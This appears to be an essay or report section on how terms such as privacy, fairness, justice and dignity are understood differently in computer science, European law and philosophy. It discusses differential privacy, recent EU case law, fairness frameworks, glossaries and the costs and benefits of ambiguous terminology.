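It would remain a substantive question whether an institution owes people reasons even when audits show that its program is accurate and unbiased. Someone who cares only about results may say no, while someone who thinks that respecting people requires giving them reasons will say yes. The GDPR follows the second view for fully automated decisions with significant effects. Legislators chose that view and could not have derived it from the meaning of "explainability".

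### Privacy as a mathematical limit

Explaining one person's score can expose information about others. The Vienna expert wanted CK to see a year's worth of other people's scores. Whether showing her those scores would violate anyone's privacy depends partly on what "privacy" means.

Computer scientists often use "privacy" to mean differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of an analysis. A simple example is randomised response, a survey technique for embarrassing questions. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

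Someone who has cheated says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4, or 3/4, while someone who has not cheated says "yes" with probability 1/4. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from a cheat as from an honest taxpayer, and the reverse is true of a "no". If a neighbour initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that someone has cheated, hearing that person say "yes" should raise the figure to about 43 per cent. The neighbour learns something, but the respondent can still plausibly say that the coin determined the answer.

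The researchers can still estimate how common cheating is. If a share p of people have cheated, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. So if 350 of the 1,000 people say "yes", the estimate for p is 20 per cent. The estimate is less precise, with a margin of error about 2.4 times as large as if everyone told the truth.

The general definition applies the same limit to any analysis. A procedure M satisfies differential privacy at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in only one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs,

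Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The largest ratio allowed is e^ε. In the survey it is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but usually requires more random noise.

Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth, in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), test the definition of differential privacy on a study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a man smokes might read the study and raise his premiums. The study has harmed him financially, and the insurer now knows more about his health. But the study would have reached much the same conclusion without his records, so he would have suffered the same harm if he had refused to take part. By their definition, the study has not violated his privacy. Dwork and Roth accept this result because a definition that ruled out such harms would prevent researchers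 from learning anything useful about people in general.

The smoker could reply that privacy also includes control over what others can work out about him. This part of the dispute is about what "privacy" means, since both sides can agree that his participation revealed very little and that the insurer can now infer a lot. They may still disagree about whether insurers should charge smokers more, and no choice of ε will resolve that disagreement. It resembles the complaint Barocas recorded about insurers that sort customers too accurately.

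### Personal data in European law

European data protection law instead uses the concept of personal data, which covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice considered whether the same information can be personal data for one organisation but not for another.

The Single Resolution Board, a European Union agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the Board could match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees European Union bodies, objected that the Board had not told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their comments.

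The judges held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it. They also held that coded data is personal data for a recipient only if that recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people it came from. But the Board could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about possible recipients when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them from the codes.

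A procedure can therefore satisfy differential privacy and still produce personal data in the legal sense, and data can fall outside the legal definition without differential privacy. If the tax researchers store each scrambled answer beside the respondent's name, the procedure still satisfies differential privacy, but a record such as "Anna: yes" relates to an identified person and would normally be personal data. Deloitte's coded comments, by contrast, might not have been personal data in Deloitte's hands, even though nobody had added random noise to them. An engineer and a lawyer who both say that a dataset "protects privacy" may have checked different things.

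European law can also apply to the smoker's complaint. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the judges treated a credit profile that a company generates about someone as data that person has a right to see. Likewise, an insurer that uses the cancer study to calculate a named customer's risk is processing personal data, even if the study protected every participant's privacy.

The legal definition may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the European Union's digital laws. It would amend the GDPR to say that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person concerned, even if another organisation can. This is close to what the judges said about recipients such as Deloitte. After the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026, White & Case reported that the GDPR part was still under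 negotiation. The security firm usd, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement on the remaining parts in the first half of 2027. The definition matters because people's rights to see, correct and erase information under the GDPR apply only to personal data.

### Privacy in different cultures

Both the mathematical and the legal concept of privacy are designed to protect individuals. Whittlestone and colleagues gave examples of Confucian and Buddhist traditions that place less value on individual privacy. Confucian thought tends to put the collective good ahead of the individual's interests, and some Buddhist traditions regard the autonomous self as an illusion.

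These views would lead to different disagreements with a European defender of privacy. A Confucian could accept the European's definition but give privacy less weight, which is a dispute about values. A Buddhist could question whether there is a self of the kind that many European arguments for privacy assume.

The roadmap's warning against judging a culture by its philosophical classics applies here. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on them, and refuse decisions that rely on automation alone. These rights closely resemble those in the GDPR. A statute does not show what the public believes, and the Chinese state also has extensive powers of surveillance, but it would have been wrong to infer from Confucian philosophy that China would not protect personal data.

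## Ways of reconciling the meanings, and whether to do so

A court can fix the meaning of a word for everyone under its authority, as the Court of Justice did with "meaningful information". Researchers, engineers and officials can't bind one another in this way, but they can compare what they mean by a word, agree on a glossary, define a concept carefully before measuring it, or deliberately change the concept.

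### Comparing meanings side by side

Mulligan and colleagues designed a set of questions, the Fairness Analytic, for people who use the word "fair" differently. They drew on the literature of their own fields, including law, statistics and computer science, and on an earlier tool of the same kind for privacy. The Analytic has six dimensions:

- Theory: what is fairness for, and why should this be fair?
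- Relationship to society: how does fairness relate to justice, whose viewpoint matters, and where does the system begin and end?
- Unfairness: what would violate fairness, who would be responsible, and what harm would follow?
- Protection: what should fairness provide, and to whom?
- Provision: who has to behave fairly, and by what means?
- Context: where, how widely and when does fairness apply?

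The people using the tool supply the answers, so they can use it to find which question they disagree about. In the COMPAS dispute, Mulligan and colleagues thought the two sides might well agree about one part of theory, the purpose of fairness, since both could accept that it serves to treat each defendant as an individual who deserves respect. But people in the debate justified that purpose differently, some by what all individuals have in common and others by past oppression. The two sides also disagreed about protection. Northpointe and the courts wanted the same rule for everyone, while ProPublica wanted COMPAS's errors to fall equally on different groups.

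The questions about society also include whether "the system" means the scores, the judges' use of them, or the whole process of pre-trial detention. Suppose one county uses a tool only to release low-risk people automatically, and gives everyone else a full hearing. A lawyer there can challenge a mistaken high score before it does much damage. If another county automatically detains people with high scores, the same mistake could keep someone in jail for weeks. The tool's error rates could be identical in both counties, so you couldn't see this difference by comparing the scores alone.

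This analysis does not test the tool, because its designers already knew how the dispute had gone. One of them hoped to use it in 16 risk-assessment pilot programmes in California, where people could have discussed the questions before settling the design. The researchers do not report testing whether the Analytic reduces misunderstanding.

A newer tool is a set of three questions: what people are owed, on what basis, and which people are owed it. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction* (Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka, 2026) uses them to compare six conceptions of justice and the sort of pre-trial system each would support. A utilitarian system would weigh the harms of detention against the harms of release. COMPAS comes closest to this, although it estimates only the harms of release. A system based on need would consider who depends on the defendant,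 such as a single parent's child. Someone who starts from fundamental rights might reject any such system, because defendants can't contest a prediction of what they will do the way they can contest an accusation about what they did.

The map therefore includes options that an argument about error rates leaves out, such as not building the tool. But its six conceptions of justice, which the philosopher Häyry mapped and Rydenfelt developed further, all come from Western thought, so the map may be less useful to people whose idea of justice is missing. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka write that "A judgment ends a conversation; a location begins one." That is plausible, but they support it with their own analysis of four cases and did not observe any conversations.

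### Agreeing on a glossary

In 2023, experts from the European Union and the United States tried to agree on definitions. The first edition of the Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* covers 65 terms. The experts chose terms that were essential to a risk-based approach to AI and whose definitions would help the two sides cooperate. They compared existing European and American definitions, then usually picked one or combined them.

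The European and American definitions of "profiling" were easy to reconcile because both used the GDPR's definition. "Adversarial machine learning" was harder. The European definition described an attack, meaning an input that someone designs to make a model fail, while the American definition described a field that studies attacks and how to resist them. The final entry defines the term as a practice concerned with "the design of ML algorithms that can resist security challenges", then adds a sentence about inputs designed to cause mistakes. It also lists "adversarial attack" as a synonym, which confuses the attack with the work of resisting it. The experts could have avoided this by writing two entries.

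The entry on differential privacy leaves out ε, the number that sets how strong the protection is, although the American definition had mentioned it. Engineers could therefore cite the entry whether they offer strong or very weak protection.

The experts left out terms that legislators on either side were still defining, so as not to interfere. That was sensible for officials, but it left some legally unsettled terms out of the document. They also said they were not seeking complete harmonisation, because different legal systems may need different definitions. The document invites comments but reports no test of whether readers who use it understand each other better.

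Academics from several disciplines discussed a glossary for AI ethics at a workshop in February 2024. Queen Mary University of London's account of the workshop, *Terminology in AI and Ethics*, warns against "merely settling for static definitions". The participants' main example was fairness. Technical researchers first discussed it using formal measures such as equalised odds, but the debate later widened to how systems distribute resources and represent people. If a glossary had defined fairness as equalised odds, these later concerns would have seemed to be about something other than fairness.

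Regular revision would help with this, and the EU and US experts called their list preliminary. But revision would not help when people disagree about what a word currently means, as they do with "fairness". For such words, a glossary could list the rival senses and who uses each.

### Defining a concept before measuring it

Researchers often want to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as fairness or a patient's need for care. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought methods for doing this from the social sciences into computing. Under this approach, researchers must say what a concept means before they can judge whether a measure captures it.

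Suppose a hospital wants to give extra care to the patients who need it most, and measures need by the cost of each patient's treatment last year. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises the checks that Jacobs and Wallach propose, which the hospital could apply like this:

- Reliability: does the same patient get a similar score when the hospital repeats the measurement?
- Content validity: does cost capture every relevant aspect of need? It does not if some ill people never see a doctor.
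- Convergent validity: does it agree with other measures, such as nurses' assessments?
- Discriminant validity: does it also pick up something else, such as the quality of a patient's insurance?
- Predictive validity: does it predict related outcomes, such as emergency admissions?
- Hypothesis validity: does it fit what doctors already know, for example that people with several chronic illnesses tend to need more care?

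The hospital cannot interpret the results until it defines "need". One patient may be gravely ill but unable to benefit from extra care, while another is less ill but could stay out of hospital with it. The first has the greater need if need means severity of illness, and the second if it means ability to benefit. The checks can expose a bad measure of either, but the hospital has to choose between the two meanings on other grounds.

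This approach can sometimes show that a measure fails by its own standard. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) criticises a measure that is supposed to express equality but permits severe discrimination against a small enough group. Suppose a measure multiplies each group's excess error rate by its share of the population, and passes any result below one percentage point. A program with an error rate 50 points higher for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would still pass, because 50 × 0.01 is 0.5. The designers should change the measure or stop calling it a measure of equality. Even someone who thinks fairness is not about equality can accept that criticism.

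Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, apply similar standards to AI research in general. They illustrate the three parts of their account of conceptual rigour with the word "hallucination", which researchers have used for nonsense, for factual errors, and for statements that do not appear in the program's input or in its training data. Suppose a program summarising a patient's records adds, correctly, that her medicine can cause drowsiness. If the records don't mention this, the program has hallucinated in one sense but made no factual error.

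Conceptual clarity requires researchers to say which sense of a term they mean. Conceptual systematisation requires them to turn that sense into an explicit definition for the task, for example by specifying whether a reasonable inference from the records counts as a hallucination. Terminological rigour requires them to choose a word that does not mislead. "Hallucination" suggests that the program perceives things, so "unsupported statement" might be better here.

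These decisions are up to researchers, many of whom still skip them. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) finds that they often focus on measuring fairness and overlook the need to define it for the context. Validity checks are also limited, since they can show that cost is a poor measure of need but not that doctors and engineers now understand each other.

### Changing a concept on purpose

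Conceptual engineering means assessing concepts and trying to improve them. Some philosophers apply it to "responsibility gaps", cases where an AI system causes harm and nobody seems to be responsible. Suppose a self-driving car kills a pedestrian in a way that nobody could have foreseen. Nobody is responsible if responsibility requires foresight, but the manufacturer may be if it means a duty to explain what happened and compensate the family. These philosophers argue that the dispute is partly about the concept of responsibility, and that people should choose between versions of it by asking why the concept matters. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, also treats the idea of a responsibility gap as open to revision.

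A talk called *Responsibility gaps meet Wittgenstein* (2025) takes this approach to the question of whether a language model's output is speech. People sometimes call it speech and sometimes do not, and the speaker considers neither usage more correct. The speaker therefore argues that lawmakers should adopt whichever concept best serves "the societal goals we set", and thinks this means not counting the output as speech. But people who disagree about those goals will probably disagree about the definition too.

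*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* recalls an older objection to this kind of revision. Rudolf Carnap wanted scientists to replace everyday concepts with similar but more exact ones. P. F. Strawson objected that this merely changes the subject. A law that makes the car's manufacturer pay may be a good idea, but the pedestrian's family cannot learn from it whether anyone was to blame. Lawmakers can partly meet the objection by calling the manufacturer "liable" and leaving the question of blame open.

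Somebody also has to decide whose goals and values shape the new concept. Anna Alexandrova, who co-wrote the roadmap, and Mark Fabian have worked on this problem for concepts such as well-being, which both describe and evaluate. Researchers could treat "well-being" as a technical term, or make the value judgement themselves. Alexandrova and Fabian think that, especially for public policy, researchers should instead make that judgement through a legitimate political process that includes everyone with a stake in the research. They tried this by developing a concept of "thriving" with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity.

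The project suggests that the method is feasible, but it did not test whether people understood each other better afterwards. Agreement is also likely easier to reach in a charity with a common purpose than among defendants, victims and courts.

*We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* rejects this approach to making measures politically legitimate. It accepts that many measures involve value-laden choices, meaning choices that the evidence does not settle and that have morally significant consequences. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is not value-laden, because nothing moral depends on it. But the paper argues that supporters of alignment have not established a basic premise of their approach. One reason for doubt is that stakeholders can disagree, and a majority might choose a definition of "fair" that harms a minority. Consultation at least lets people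 object before researchers settle the definition, but somebody still has to decide whom to invite and what to do if the participants cannot agree.

A concept that everyone accepts may still be hard to measure. Alexandrova and Alessandra Basso studied the World Inequality Report 2022 and found tensions between the demands on a measure of inequality. According to LSE's *Measurement requires compromises* (2026), they concluded that researchers need to compromise case by case.

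### What helps people work together

Interdisciplinary teams may need other things more than better definitions. Cushing, Little and Osti (2026), in *Reciprocal Collaboration*, describe research in which scholars from the arts, humanities and social sciences complained that scientists and engineers had "co-opted" their terms without involving them. The scholars also complained of too little time, few chances to lead projects, and different professional rewards, problems that a glossary would do little to solve.

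Cushing and colleagues find more encouraging evidence in libraries, archives and museums. In a study of five merged institutions in Australia and New Zealand, staff reported better communication, partly through joint meetings and partly through growing respect for each other's skills. In a separate survey, librarians, archivists and curators did not see their roles as similar, but regarded the differences as a reason to collaborate. This evidence is self-reported and does not concern AI, but it suggests that people can work together well without thinking alike, as long as the arrangement gives them reasons to talk. When managers merged institutions to cut jobs, staff were likely to retreat into their own disciplines.

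### Whether to remove the ambiguity

Precision can also make cooperation harder. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) is mainly about language models that settle the meaning of contested words for their users, but some of its argument also applies to people. People with different grievances, including debt, housing and wages, united behind the slogan "we are the 99%". Diplomats leave clauses open so that states with different interests can sign the same agreement. The paper connects these cases with Star and Griesemer's idea of a boundary object, a shared category loose enough for groups to cooperate around without agreeing on its meaning. If somebody fixes the meaning, the groups may discover they wanted different things and stop cooperating.

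"Trustworthy AI" seems to work this way in the introduction to the Trade and Technology Council glossary. In the European account, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The American list includes safety, explainability, privacy and fairness, but not lawfulness. The introduction gives both without choosing between them, and the experts could still agree that they wanted trustworthy AI and start work on narrower terms.

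The best reply is that ambiguity often only postpones a choice. Police and civil rights groups might both support a "fair" risk assessment tool, but the software needs a specific cut-off. If the groups don't choose one, a programmer or vendor will. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite work by Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller, who found that machine learning forces policymakers to state their objectives and so exposes trade-offs. Exposing them can break up a coalition, but it helps anyone on the losing side of a trade-off that nobody had mentioned.

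Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that removing ambiguity is sometimes right, but they worry more about how it happens. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depicted "sex acts", which state law prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes or no answer would hide that. A clearer definition would help only up to a point, because a word can have a single meaning and still have vague boundaries, as "tall" does. One proposal for content moderation is to give a model several paraphrases of a policy. If its verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who write the policy, who can see where the wording needs work.

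*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* makes the opposing case, that ambiguity lets speakers benefit from confusion. It coins the word "glosslighting" for using a technical term in a way that evokes its familiar meaning, while still being able to retreat to the technical one. To the public, an "aligned" system sounds like one that shares human values. Developers may mean only that it does well on a narrow substitute, such as a model of people's stated preferences. A company can gain trust from the broad meaning, then fall back on the narrow one when challenged. The paper counts this as glosslighting even if it isn't deliberate, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable.

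But borrowed words can be useful. The paper itself mentions that psychologists' work on reward influenced learning algorithms, which later helped neuroscientists explain how dopamine neurons work. A standard based on foreseeable misunderstanding is also hard to meet, since almost any technical use of "fair" or "private" will mislead somebody. The paper quotes headlines that repeat misleading terms, but these do not show how many readers took the terms literally. It responds that metaphors did less harm when they circulated mainly among experts who knew their limits, and that researchers now know a much wider audience will hear them.

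These arguments are compatible because they concern different situations. Diplomats who sign an open clause know that it is open, but a customer who hears that a chatbot is "aligned" probably doesn't know that the word has a narrow sense. So ambiguity is much easier to defend when everyone involved knows about it and nobody yet has to act on a particular meaning than when one side uses it to sell a product or justify a decision to people who cannot tell which meaning applies.

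### Dignity, solidarity and the other less studied terms

Much of this work concerns fairness and justice, and it covers several other terms on the roadmap's list far less. Mulligan and colleagues mention a wider project that includes privacy, accountability, transparency and explanation, but they do not name dignity or solidarity as part of it.

The Fairness Analytic includes dignity as one possible purpose of fairness and as something people can lose through unfairness. It briefly explains dignity as the "ability to participate", and lists not being "viewed as a statistic" separately, under individuality. In ordinary speech, "dignity" could mean either. Suppose two defendants say a risk score offends their dignity. One wants a chance to challenge the score, while the other objects to anyone using statistics about other people to decide whether to jail him. A hearing about the score might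 satisfy the first but not the second.

Solidarity is similarly unclear. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka describe community food networks that charge wealthier members more to subsidise poorer ones. Many people would call this solidarity, though the map places it under justice based on need. Healthy people who share insurance risks with the sick may also be showing solidarity, but they get something in return, because they could fall ill themselves. Someone who appeals to solidarity when objecting to an insurer's precise sorting of customers could have either idea in mind.

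The work on "thriving" comes close to self-actualisation, and the Analytic lists self-development among the possible reasons for wanting fairness. Its examples do not include empowerment or convenience. Convenience may need analysis too, even though it seems simple, because people can disagree about whose convenience matters. For example, a one-click loan is convenient both for a borrower in a hurry and for a lender who would prefer that borrowers not read the terms.
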